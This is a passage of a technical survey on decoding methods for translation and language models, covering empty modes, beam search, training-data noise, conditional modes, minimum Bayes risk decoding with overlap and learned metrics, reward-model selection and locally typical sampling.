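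### Is the model at fault, or the search for the mode?

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model for empty modes, which seems natural if changes to training can remove most of them. Eikema and Aziz instead blame searching for the mode, and argue that we should judge a model by drawing samples from it.

Eikema and Aziz trained models for English paired with German, for which they had 5.9 million sentence pairs, and with Nepali and Sinhala, for which there is very little data. For the sampling analysis, they used no label smoothing, drew 1,000 random translations of each source sentence, and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On news, the samples covered on average 6.9% to 9.1% of the total probability for English and German, depending on the direction. On the test sentences for Nepali and Sinhala, they covered 0.2% to 0.9%. Coverage rose to between 16% and 58% on sentences held back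 from the training collections, which were more like the training data.

For more than 40% of the news sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. The samples included the beam search translation for fewer than half of the sentences, and for fewer than a tenth in Nepali and Sinhala. Beam search therefore often returns a translation that would rarely be sampled from the model.

Empty translations were also rare. Across the test sets, between 2.8% and 33.3% of source sentences produced at least one in 1,000 samples, and those sentences produced 1.2 on average. Over all sentences, even the test set with the 33.3% share had only about 0.4 empty translations per 1,000 samples.

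Eikema and Aziz also compared samples and beam search outputs with human translations of the held-back sentences. They measured sentence length and the frequencies of single words, adjacent word pairs, and ordered pairs of words separated by other words. On nearly all these measures, the samples were closer to the human translations than the beam search outputs were. Beam search outputs were usually too short, while the samples were about the right length.

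Eikema and Aziz call the mode "essentially arbitrary" because it has so little probability. If that were right, exact search at a fixed length should also return more or less arbitrary translations, but it matched beam search in Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment. (The 48.3% of sentences on which it finished may have been the easier ones.) Individual samples were clearly worse than beam search, averaging 20.5 against 34.9 on English-to-German news, as measured by METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation. Probability does help to pick out good translations, as long as very short ones are excluded. The samples also included good translations, since the best of 30, chosen using the human translation, scored 35.7. Eikema and Aziz therefore propose choosing the sample most similar to the others, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding.

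I think the two sides are describing the same small error in different ways. Human translators hardly ever leave a news sentence blank, so a model that gives the empty translation a log probability of −9.41, or about 1 in 12,000, has made a mistake. The mistake barely affects samples. But individual full translations also have tiny probabilities, and exact search returns the empty translation whenever it is more probable than every one of them. The all-heads list involves no such error, because it really is the coin's most probable list. The empty translation is atypical because its probability is too high, and that high probability is itself an error in the learned score. As with all heads, a KL penalty would do little to prevent this output, since always returning the empty translation gives a KL divergence of only about 9.4 nats from Shi and colleagues' model.

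### Tasks with one right answer

Searching for the mode rarely gives an empty output on the simpler task of inflecting words, which suggests that it isn't always a bad idea. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) tried exact search with two model designs on 90 languages. Given the German word "Bruder" (brother) and the instruction to put it in the genitive plural, for example, a model has to spell out "Brüder" letter by letter. The mode was never empty with a Transformer, and it was empty 2.03% of the time with a neural version of the hidden Markov model, an older statistical design.

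Search was also easy. Greedy search missed the Transformer's mode in fewer than 1% of cases, and beam search with a width of 10 always found it. The best answer had an average log probability of −0.62 (a probability of about 54%), while the empty string averaged −6.56. Wider beams did not reduce the Transformer's accuracy.

Forster and colleagues offer two explanations and state that their results cannot decide between them. One is that inflection nearly always has one correct answer, whereas a sentence has many correct translations that must share the probability. The other is that the translation models may have too little data for such a hard task. Results from Zarma, a West African language with only 56 training examples, support the second explanation. The hidden Markov model's most probable output was empty for 81% of the Zarma test words.

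Stahlberg returned to the question with Kulikov and Kumar and found strong evidence for the first explanation. They trained the same kind of Transformer to translate and to correct grammatical errors, which has fewer good answers. In translation, BLEU peaked at a beam width of 4 and then fell sharply, and even a beam of 500 missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences. In grammar correction, quality levelled off instead of falling, and beams wider than 10 made no search errors. The best correction had about 40% of the probability on average. Within translation, search errors were also more common for sentences whose human translations varied more, when comparing sentences of similar length.

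Ambiguity explains why each good translation has so little probability, but not why a bad one gets more. Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, suggests that the cause is how models generalise. The training data usually contains only one translation of each sentence, and the model has to handle sentences that weren't in it. It therefore treats similar contexts as the same, although people might continue them differently, and gives some probability to continuations that don't fit. Over a whole sentence, these small errors can add up to a bad mode. Eikema concludes that we shouldn't expect good modes, not that they are impossible. The paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, and the success of separate end tokens shows that at least the empty mode depends on design details that people can change.

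### Newer translation systems and language models

Translation systems in production still usually use narrow beams, with widths of 4 to 10, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), which lists the beam search curse among the method's limitations. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that wide beams in multilingual systems also produced text in the wrong language more often, which lowered BLEU.

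Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested beam widths up to 7 and left out wider beams because of the older findings. With NLLB-200, a 202-language model, about half of the 124 target languages gained from a width of 7. Features of the languages, such as word order and the amount of training data, explained about half of the variation in how much more probable the translations became when the beam was widened from 1 to 7, but only 9% of the variation in how much better they became.

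*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) ran exact search on LLaMA models, which have more than ten times as many parameters as the earlier translation models, and found that their modes were still often empty. Such tests need the model's probability for every possible next token, which outsiders can usually get only from models with published weights. Large language models may still be less prone to the curse. *Salute the Classic* (2024), which trained Llama 2 models to translate from German to English, suggests that beam search may no longer be a problem. Its models scored 41.6 BLEU with a beam of 5, against 39.2 with sampling that strongly favoured likely tokens. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) also found a beam of 5 consistently better than sampling. But older systems did well at that width too, so these comparisons reveal little about the mode itself.

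## Bad modes in perfectly trained models: the effect of rare, repetitive noise

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that if recent language models still have empty modes, better training might not remove them. A model could match the distribution of its training texts perfectly and still have a useless mode if a tiny share of those texts were bad in the same way. By a perfect match, they mean that the model gives every possible output its true probability, including good translations that happen to be missing from the data.

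### How rare the noise can be

Suppose a sentence has $N$ good translations, all equally likely. Now replace a random share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples with one of $K$ bad outputs, also equally likely. A perfectly trained model then gives each good translation a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad output a probability of $\varepsilon/K$. The bad outputs are the more probable ones when

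$$\frac{\varepsilon}{K}>\frac{1-\varepsilon}{N},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \varepsilon>\frac{K}{N+K}$$

With 10 bad outputs and 20 good translations, the mode is a bad output only if more than a third of the data is noise. Yoshida and colleagues contrast this with the abstract of a scientific paper, which they suppose people could write in $2^{100}$ ways. Still with 10 bad outputs, the threshold falls to $7.9\times10^{-30}$. If one example in a trillion were noise, the mode would be a bad output, even though sampling from the model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion draws.

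Rare noise produces a bad mode only if it is repetitive. With one bad output instead of ten, the threshold for 20 translations falls from 33% to about 5%, because all the noise's probability goes to that one output. Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors. When the noise is rare, the logarithm of the threshold is close to $\ln K-\ln N$, the entropy of the noise minus the entropy of the good outputs. For the abstracts, that is 2.3 − 69.3, or −67 nats. If each additional word adds a similar amount of entropy to the good outputs, the tolerable share of noise shrinks exponentially with length.

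Good outputs are rarely equally likely in practice, so a bad output is the mode only if it is more probable than the most probable good one. Take the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and suppose one in a million lists of 100 tosses comes out blank. The blank list is more probable than any list with two or more tails, and nearly all the lists the coin produces are of that kind. But it is less probable than the all-heads list, which remains the mode. *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida's doctoral thesis, therefore concludes only that the mode in such cases will be either bad or atypical.

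### Noise in translation data

Real training data contain this kind of noise. The thesis examines Europarl, a widely used collection of translated proceedings of the European Parliament. Of its 1.9 million German–English pairs, about 0.39% pair German text with an empty English side, which makes the empty string the most common English "sentence". At that rate, an empty translation becomes the mode once a sentence has more than about 255 equally likely translations, or roughly eight independent choices between two wordings. The German texts without a translation are mostly short, with a median of 35 characters, so the rate may be lower for long sentences. But if a 500-character translation has one choice between two equally likely wordings every 25 characters, even a rate of one in a million would make the empty translation the mode.

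One objection, which the thesis acknowledges, is that developers can delete empty translations before training, and the models that Stahlberg and Byrne tested had never seen one. *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (2021) cites the same fact as a reason to look for the stage of modeling at which some sequences get unreasonably high probabilities. According to the thesis, the remaining data still contain translations that break off early. In one Europarl pair, a German sentence that means "And the lyrics continue:" is translated as just "And". A model that has learned that a translation may stop after one word could reasonably give some probability to stopping before the first. But that generalization is still an error by the model, so the argument about perfect models doesn't fully explain the empty modes found in 2019.

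The evidence is better for another kind of noise, in which the "translation" is a copy of the source sentence. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that copies made up between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs in two standard datasets. For English to French, beam search returned copies 2.6% of the time with a beam width of 1 and 3.5% with a width of 20. They then deliberately added copies to data that had none and trained models on it. With 1% copies, the BLEU score at a beam width of 20 fell by 3.3 points. With 10%, the score fell by more than half at every beam width they tried except 1 (greedy search).

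Ott and colleagues also explained how this happens. The model gives the first word of a copy a low probability, close to the true rate of copying. After about three copied words, it gives each further copied word a probability close to 1. A narrow beam drops the copy at the start, but a wide one keeps it until it is more probable than the real translations, whose probabilities keep falling. Filtering the training data and rejecting copies during the search removed most of the damage. In a similar experiment, *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) found that training data with about 10% copies led to beam search output with about 50% copies.

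### Noise that harms samples instead

Noise can also be too varied to affect the mode. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model trained on good 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten misspellings on average, and the chance that it has none is $0.9^{100}$, or about 2.7 in 100,000. (The paper gives $10^{-100}$, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) But the mode is a story without errors, because the correct spelling of each word is the most likely one.

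Common sampling methods reduce this problem by making improbable words rarer or excluding them, but an improbable word is not necessarily a mistake. The thesis gives an example with the same mathematics but no mistakes. In sentences such as "Joe eats delicious toast", each of the four slots holds either one common word, with a probability of 10%, or one of 90 rare words, each with a probability of 1%. About 66% of samples contain only rare words, while the mode contains only common ones. Such a mode would be dull in fiction but might suit a technical manual well.

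### Exact modes of larger models

Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on five models to see what their modes look like. The two small ones were a Chinese-to-English translation model and a version of GPT-2 trained to write the last sentence of a short story. The other three had 7 billion parameters each. LLaMA-7B is a general language model that was not trained to follow instructions, while Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of it that others had trained on instructions and conversations.

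| Model | Inputs | Empty modes | Other faults in the modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model | 2,002 sentences | 57.7% | none reported |
| GPT-2 for stories | 1,571 stories | 28.7% | none reported |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 prompts | 70.7% | often repeats the prompt |
| Alpaca | 1,000 prompts | 16% | a "no output" placeholder for 46 prompts |
| Guanaco | 1,000 prompts | 7.7% | often returns part of the prompt |

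Non-empty modes were often good, especially for questions with one short answer. For example, LLaMA-7B's mode is "Gmail" when asked for the name of Google's email service. Modes were empty more often for open-ended requests, such as when Alpaca was asked for advice on photographing stars. Some non-empty modes are fluent but poor. Guanaco's most probable answer to a question about how to learn guitar is "guitar", and its most probable answer about the band Daft Punk is that they are still together, although they split up in 2021.

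Empty outputs are rare. Their probability (geometric mean over prompts) is about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA-7B, 1 in 56,000 for Alpaca and 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco. For the translation model, this probability falls as the source sentence gets longer, but the empty output is more often the mode because the probability of each good translation falls faster.

The threshold predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show where the empty output's probability comes from. A probability of 1 in 9,000 compares with those of the good outputs in the same way whether it comes from noise in the data or an error in the model. For the story model, Yoshida and colleagues attribute the probability to model error. The training stories were much cleaner than translation data, and they suspect that the model kept some of GPT-2's earlier tendencies about when to end a text.

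### Excluding a known fault

An example in the thesis combines both kinds of noise. A television with a damaged cable adds static to every frame and shows a black screen instead of one frame in a thousand. Predicting the next frame by sampling will give static, and choosing the mode will give a black screen. But the most probable frame that isn't black is a clean picture. Yoshida and colleagues call this a conditional mode, the most probable output among those with a chosen property. Conditioning rescales the probabilities of the remaining outputs but doesn't change their order.

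For the two small models, they fixed the length of the output. Exact search at a fixed length is slow, so they stopped at 12 tokens. For one Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable translation was empty, with a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a probability of about 1 in 15,000. For ten randomly selected stories, all 30 endings of 8, 10 and 12 tokens were grammatical and relevant. Like Stahlberg and Byrne's fixed-length translations, these endings are evidence against Eikema and Aziz's view that the mode is essentially arbitrary.

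Yoshida and colleagues report that the empty translations masked no other faults, but some of their own examples fit this claim a little less well. For a sentence about the sale of a steelworks, the best ten-token output was "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", a diplomatic title unrelated to the source. Many translations of the longer sentences also broke off in the middle because 12 tokens were too few.

For realistic lengths they used an approximation. Let $a$ be the desired property and $y_{\le t}$ the first $t$ tokens of an output. By Bayes' rule,

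$$\log P(y_{\le t}\mid a)=\log P(y_{\le t})+\log P(a\mid y_{\le t})-\log P(a)$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so beam search can ignore it. A small classifier estimates the middle term, the chance that an output with this beginning will end up with the property. Yoshida and colleagues trained one to predict how many tokens were left, and compared the search it guided with a plain beam search that only had to stop at the required length. With a beam size of 5 and the required length set to that of the human translation, the guided search found the more probable output for 62.5% of sentences and the plain search for 26.4%. The guided translations also scored higher on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning (63.9 against 59.9), but BLEU scores were practically the same. A real system would not know the length of the human translation and would have to predict it.

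Requiring a set output length did not remove other noise. For one long sentence about restaurant prices, guided search produced a complete translation at 58 tokens. When required to produce 65 tokens, both guided search and plain search filled the extra space with the reference number of a United Nations document.

LLaMA-7B's answers had too many kinds of faults for a rule about length to be enough, so Yoshida and colleagues trained the classifier on labels from a reward model. They labeled an answer good if it wasn't empty and scored above 2.15. On 248 new prompts, three human raters preferred the guided answers 55.0% of the time and ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time, with ties for the rest. The reward model scored the guided answers higher 64.9% of the time and the beam search answers higher 18.1% of the time. This wider gap is unsurprising, since the classifier that guided the search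 was trained on the reward model's scores.

Some guided answers were still bad. One repeated that Bruce Lee would be 76 years old if he were alive until it ran out of space, and another claimed that long walks do nothing for your health. Yoshida and colleagues suspect that the reward model doesn't penalize repetition. That can't be the whole explanation, because both answers are among the ten whose reward fell most compared with ordinary beam search. The classifier probably misjudged them before they were finished.

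### Faults in a learned reward

A reward model can have a more severe form of the same weakness. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, the overrated output C had the highest reward but was so rare that it hardly affected the average.

Because probabilities add up to one, a bad output can be the mode only if it is more common than each good one. Rewards have no fixed total, so a bad output can have the highest reward however rare it is.

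Training with a KL penalty falls in between, because rarity still counts. If the faulty outputs have a total base probability of $\varepsilon$ and each scores at least $\Delta$ more than every good one, then in the tilted distribution

$$\frac{P(\text{faulty})}{P(\text{good})}\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

This formula does not include the number of distinct faulty outputs, so a million different misspelled answers with inflated scores do as much damage as a single stock phrase with the same total probability. Only the stock phrase would affect the mode.

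Mistakes by human raters can also produce a bad mode in a model trained on rewards. In the thesis's example, a request for a sonnet has $2^{100}$ equally likely good responses, and an ideal model samples from everything that would get the top rating. "I can't" becomes the mode unless the chance that the base model writes it, times the chance that a rater mistakenly gives it the top rating, is below $2^{-100}$. To avoid this, at least one of the two chances would have to be below about one in $10^{15}$. Real chatbots are much less varied than this ideal model. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for such a sonnet 20 times in July 2023, 18 of the responses began with "Upon", so its mode may well have been a decent poem.

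Excluding one known fault still leaves others that could be the mode. If there are $2^{100}$ good abstracts, the mode of a model without empty outputs could still be a copy of the prompt or an endless loop, unless each of these were rarer than about one in $10^{30}$. Excluding one fault may be enough when there are only 20 good translations, which fits the mostly clean results on short sentences.

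Looping text is a strong candidate for the next fault. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) found that it had surprisingly low perplexity, meaning that the model gave its tokens high probabilities. Loops also appear in ordinary samples. In *CASTILLO* (2025), a study of response lengths, 11 of 13 language models produced some outputs that were repetitive, incoherent or suddenly long-winded. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) prompted models without the usual chat formatting and found degenerate text, often with long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of outputs. The rate ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models.

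With a learned reward, excluding the faulty output that scores highest makes the search return the output with the next-highest score. That output is good only if its score is correct.

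## Minimum Bayes risk decoding: choosing the output that agrees with the other samples

Unlike excluding faults one at a time, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding doesn't require someone to have already noticed the faults. It draws many outputs from the model, measures how similar each one is to the others, and returns the one with the highest average similarity. An empty translation can be the model's most probable output and still not be chosen, because it resembles almost nothing else the model produces.

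The rule comes from statistical decision theory, and researchers used it in speech recognition and translation long before neural translation systems existed. Eikema and Aziz (2021) recount in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* that most later versions for neural translation compared the outputs of a beam search with one another. In their earlier paper on MAP decoding, they had proposed comparing random samples instead.

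### The rule

The utility $u(y,h)$ is a number for how good the output $h$ would be if $y$ were the ideal answer. For translation it is usually a measure of similarity such as METEOR. Nobody knows the ideal answer in advance, so the rule uses the model's own distribution in its place:

$$h^*=\arg\max_h\;\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,u(y,h)$$

The "risk" in the name is the average loss, which is minus the average utility.

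Suppose the utility is 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. Then every term of the sum is zero except the one with $y=h$, so the sum equals $\pi_0(h)$ and the rule returns the mode. MAP decoding is therefore MBR decoding with a utility that gives no credit to paraphrases.

Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so in practice one draws $N$ samples and uses them both as the candidates and as pseudo-references, which stand in for the ideal answer.

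$$\hat h=\arg\max_{h\in\{y_1,\dots,y_N\}}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}u(y_i,h)$$

In an example with ten samples, nine are differently worded translations and one is empty. The similarity is 0.6 between any two translations, 0 between the empty output and any translation, and 1 between any output and itself. Each translation scores $(1+8\times0.6+0)/10=0.58$, and the empty output scores 0.10. With exact match as the utility, all ten would tie at 0.10. The calculation doesn't use the probability of any individual string, so the result is the same even if the empty output is the mode.

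When decoding picks the mode, the share a bad output needs to win shrinks toward zero as the number of good translations grows. Under MBR decoding, a bad output with a share of $\varepsilon$ scores $\varepsilon$, while each good one scores about $0.6\,(1-\varepsilon)$ when there are many of them. The bad output therefore wins only if its share is above 37.5%, however many good translations there are. This threshold depends on how similar the good outputs are. If they are stories with an average similarity of only 0.05, a stock answer wins once its share passes about 5%.

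### Agreement on what?

The biased coin shows how much the chosen output depends on the utility. If the utility is the number of positions at which two lists of 100 tosses agree, a list with $k$ tails agrees with a random list at $90-0.8k$ positions on average, which is 90 for all heads and 82 for a list with ten tails. All heads wins, and if it is not among the samples, the sample with the fewest tails wins. If the utility is instead minus the difference in the number of tails, the winner is a list with ten tails, which is in the middle of the typical set. MBR decoding avoids outputs that are unusual by the chosen measure, but with some measures it still selects the mode.

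In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich found that MBR decoding produces common words too often and rare words too seldom, though less so than beam search. They attribute this bias to their utility functions, which measured overlap in wording. A rare word seldom appears in the other samples, so it adds little to a translation's score.

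The choice of utility also affected output length. For German to French, human translations averaged 20.2 tokens and random samples 20.0, while MBR outputs averaged between 18.0 and 20.9. Both extremes came from versions of chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. The longest translations came from a version that puts more weight on covering everything in the reference, and the shortest from one that puts more on adding nothing to it.

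Many metrics give a different score when the candidate and the reference are swapped. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, scored both directions and varied the weight of each. Giving the reverse direction more weight worsened results when the utility was BLEU or chrF, but mostly improved them when it was BERTScore, which compares words by their neural representations. Each metric's pattern was similar across language pairs.

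### Results with overlap metrics

Eikema and Aziz tested the rule with 30 samples per sentence and METEOR as the utility. It scored 34.9 METEOR from English to Nepali, against 31.3 for beam search, and 34.8 from English to Sinhala, against 30.3. It scored lower than beam search on English-to-German news, 31.5 against 34.9, and slightly lower from Nepali and Sinhala into English. The gains are a little less impressive because the same metric was used to select the translations and to evaluate them.

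Thirty samples are few for such spread-out distributions. In their follow-up, Eikema and Aziz increased the number of samples from 30 to 405. Quality rose steadily, as measured both by the metric used as the utility and by BLEU, which was not the utility. They found no equivalent of the beam search curse.

Müller and Sennrich trained translation models on data in which some target sentences were copies of the source. When about 10% of the training pairs were copies, about 50% of beam search outputs were copies, compared with less than 10% of MBR outputs. This is expected if MBR decoding chooses a bad output only when similar outputs make up a large share of the samples. For Arabic to German, MBR decoding scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than beam search when between 5% and 25% of the training pairs were copies. Müller and Sennrich concede that the setting is artificial, since anyone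 can filter out copies.

Hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source, are harder to filter. Müller and Sennrich trained a model on medical texts and tested it on four other kinds of text, including laws and film subtitles. MBR decoding reduced hallucinations and beat beam search on two of the four. On text like the training data, it did almost as well as beam search.

### The cost of comparing everything

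With $N$ samples, the rule needs $N^2$ comparisons. A thousand samples mean a million comparisons for every sentence, and each comparison may require running a neural network.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer pseudo-references than candidates, since an average changes little after a moderate number of terms. Comparing 405 samples with one another takes 164,025 comparisons. Eikema and Aziz got better translations by comparing 1,005 candidates with 100 pseudo-references, which takes 100,500. They also proposed ranking the candidates with a faster metric first and applying the slower one only to the best. Other methods reuse work between comparisons. If a metric first converts each sentence separately into a list of numbers, one can do that once per sample and repeat only the short final step for each pair.

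### Learned metrics as utilities

The utility is now often a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. MBR decoding then maximizes a learned score, much as best-of-n does with a reward model, except that the network scores each candidate by comparing it with the other samples.

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, tried minimum Bayes risk decoding with BLEURT. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence and hired professional translators to mark errors in the resulting translations, with five points for a major error and one for most minor ones. The table gives the average error points for English to German. YiSi is a neural similarity measure that isn't trained on human ratings.

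| Translation | Human error score (lower is better) | BLEU | Log probability under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.03 | 34.3 | −11.5 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.86 | 34.7 | −11.2 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.14 | 34.2 | −13.2 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.45 | 34.2 | −11.4 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | 1.57 | 29.2 | −18.7 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | 1.66 | 25.4 | −24.4 |
| Human translation | 0.39 | 31.5 | −38.0 |

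The BLEURT translations were significantly better than those from beam search, although the model assigned them far lower probabilities, and human translations lower ones still. In one German sentence, an outbreak came "mit Ansage", an idiom for something everyone could see coming. Beam search translated it literally as "with announcement", with a log probability of −2.8. A human translator wrote "predictably", which is better but had a log probability of −18.1.

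Improbable translations were not necessarily good. Freitag and colleagues tried best-of-n with $n=1{,}000$, selecting the sample that scored highest on COMET-QE, a learned metric that rates a translation without a reference. On a scale from 0 to 6, professional translators gave beam search 4.47 and MBR with BLEURT 4.67, but gave the translations selected by two versions of COMET-QE only 4.05 and 3.44. Some of these translations had serious errors or were unrelated to the source. The COMET-QE selections had log probabilities of about −32, between those of the BLEURT and the human translations.

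Freitag and colleagues suggest that comparing each sample with the others is a safeguard that COMET-QE lacks. A metric that scores each sample alone may rate a nonsensical one highly, but that sample still differs from the rest. The test also changed the metric, so it can't separate the effect of the comparison from the effect of the new metric.

Agreement with the other samples fails as a safeguard when the samples are poor. With a translation model a quarter of the size, the MBR output scored slightly higher than beam search on BLEURT, at 70.5 against 69.7, but the translators' ratings fell from 4.31 to 3.55.

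### Errors that a metric overlooks

A learned metric can also miss mistakes in otherwise good translations. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used the rule to find mistakes that COMET, another metric trained on human ratings, tends to miss. They drew 100 samples per sentence and read the ones selected using COMET. In one translation, a musician left a band in 1980 instead of 1970. In another, the Algerian president Tebboune became "Tebboene". In such cases, most of the other samples had the right number or name, but that agreement had little effect on the COMET scores.

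About 4.5% of the numbers were wrong when BLEU or a version of chrF was the utility. With two versions of COMET, the rates were 7.2% and 16.6%. To test COMET itself, Amrhein and Sennrich altered single words in human translations and measured how much the average score fell. It fell by 0.232 for a changed noun, 0.068 for a changed name and 0.037 for a changed number. The order was the same when they compared the texts with human translations instead of samples, so poor samples did not cause the difference.

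They then added about 61,000 examples with wrong numbers and names to COMET's training data and lowered the scores of those examples. The new version selected fewer wrong numbers, but it still wasn't sensitive enough to a single changed digit. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers so similarly that later training can hardly separate them.

Checking the output with a second learned metric may not reveal the problem. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared many metrics with human judgement on 400 passages for each of six language pairs, using 128 translations of each passage sampled from Gemini 1.0 Pro. Selecting translations with any single learned metric also raised the scores from most of the other learned metrics, but human raters generally found the results no better than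 those of greedy search, and in a few cases significantly worse.

In one passage about an online order, the Chinese text says that the seller hasn't shipped the item yet and can do so in the afternoon. Two metrics selected a fluent translation that says the seller doesn't have the item in stock. One of them, MetricX, doesn't use the source sentence, so it can't detect a mistake that many samples share.

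These results contradict those of Freitag and colleagues, who had found gains three years earlier. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from better fluency and style. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, so selection had little left to improve, while the metrics' errors did as much harm as before. Only one rater judged each translation, so small differences are uncertain.

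One remedy was to rank the samples separately by each of several metrics and take the one with the best average rank. The best version of this method was significantly better than greedy search overall and came first in five of the six language pairs. Different metrics miss different errors, so a false translation has to score well on many of them at once to be chosen. In the example about the order, the false translation scored low on two other metrics.

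*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) looked at the same problem sentence by sentence. For English to Chinese, selecting translations with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 and lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. Lower BLEU doesn't prove the translations were worse, since Freitag and colleagues' best translations also had low BLEU scores. But COMET scores were also too high relative to human ratings. The disagreement between COMET and chrF came from about a third of the sentences.

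Pombal and colleagues correct the evaluation and leave the selection unchanged. They replace the inflated COMET score with one predicted from the scores of many other metrics, using a model trained only on translations that were not selected with COMET. For most language pairs, the predicted score ranked translations more accurately than existing metrics did. A simpler precaution is to keep the selecting metric out of the evaluation. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selected translations with one metric and evaluated them with five others, plus human ratings for English to Japanese. The results of Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the human ratings matter most.

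### Chatbots and reward models

For open-ended requests, similarity of wording is a weak guide, because two good answers may share few words. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) therefore used a language model as the judge. Prometheus, a model trained to grade answers, scored each candidate from 1 to 5, using another sample as the reference. Prometheus can also grade without a reference, so they could compare MBR decoding with best-of-n using the same judge.

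They tested five Llama chat models with 30 samples per prompt and measured how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's, correcting for length. On average, MBR decoding raised this rate by 3.6 percentage points over greedy search, and best-of-n raised it by 1.7. When MBR decoding used simple word overlap as the utility instead, the gain was 1.3 points. Using similarity between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) lowered the rate by 1.4 points, perhaps because embeddings miss small differences between similar answers.

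This is better evidence for consensus than the comparison with COMET-QE, although part of the advantage may have come from averaging 30 grades instead of relying on one. The gain levelled off at about 20 samples. To avoid the extra computation of sampling, Wu and colleagues also trained models to prefer the answers that MBR decoding had selected. The trained models generally did as well with greedy search alone as the original models did with MBR decoding.

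MBR decoding can also restrain a reward model. In an experiment that *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites, noisy preference labels made best-of-n worse beyond 16 draws. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add the two scores together and select the sample with the highest

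$$r(h)+\beta\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}u(y_i,h)$$

At β = 0 this is best-of-n, and as β grows it approaches MBR decoding. The second term serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in training but measures distance differently. Jinnai and colleagues prove that it equals minus the Wasserstein distance between the samples and a model that always answers $h$. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here the only way to do this is to move every sample's share to $h$. If the distance from $y_i$ to $h$ is defined as $-u(y_i,h)$, the Wasserstein distance is minus the average similarity.

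KL divergence depends only on probabilities, so by that measure "I will do it" and "I'll do it" are as different as any two strings, even though a similarity measure would place them close together. In the samples Jinnai and colleagues examined, an answer's log probability was only weakly related to how similar it was to the other answers.

Jinnai and colleagues drew up to 128 answers per prompt, selected among them with three fairly weak reward models, and used a stronger one, Eurus, as the gold reward. In most settings, the combined score gave a higher gold reward than either best-of-n or MBR decoding, but a lower proxy reward. The best β varied from 0.05 to 20 between settings, so choosing it requires some examples with gold rewards, though about ten were enough. They used no human raters, so a fault that Eurus shares with the weaker models would not show up in their results.

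### Locally typical sampling

Instead of comparing finished outputs, one can keep each token away from both extremes while the model writes. Most sampling rules guard only against improbable tokens. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches a threshold and drops the rest. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) proposes keeping the tokens whose minus log probability is closest to the entropy $h_t$ of the next token, that is, those with the smallest

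$$\left|-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t})-h_t\right|$$

Locally typical sampling can remove a token for being too predictable. In one slot of the "Joe eats delicious toast" example, one common word has a probability of 10% and 90 rare words have 1% each. The entropy is 4.4 nats. Each rare word's surprisal differs from the entropy by 0.2 nats, and the common word's differs by 2.1. With a threshold of 90%, locally typical sampling keeps all the rare words and drops the common one, while nucleus sampling keeps the common word and 80 of the rare ones.

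Locally typical sampling relies on the hypothesis that each word in human language carries about as much information as its context leads one to expect. *Locally Typical Sampling* supports this with human texts, in which the difference between a word's negative log probability and the entropy centres on about zero. Popular decoding methods produce text with much higher probability. According to *Exploring Sampling Techniques for Generating Melodies with a Transformer Language Model* (2023), the original experiments also found that the method produced fewer repetitive texts than nucleus sampling, and that human raters liked the results as much.

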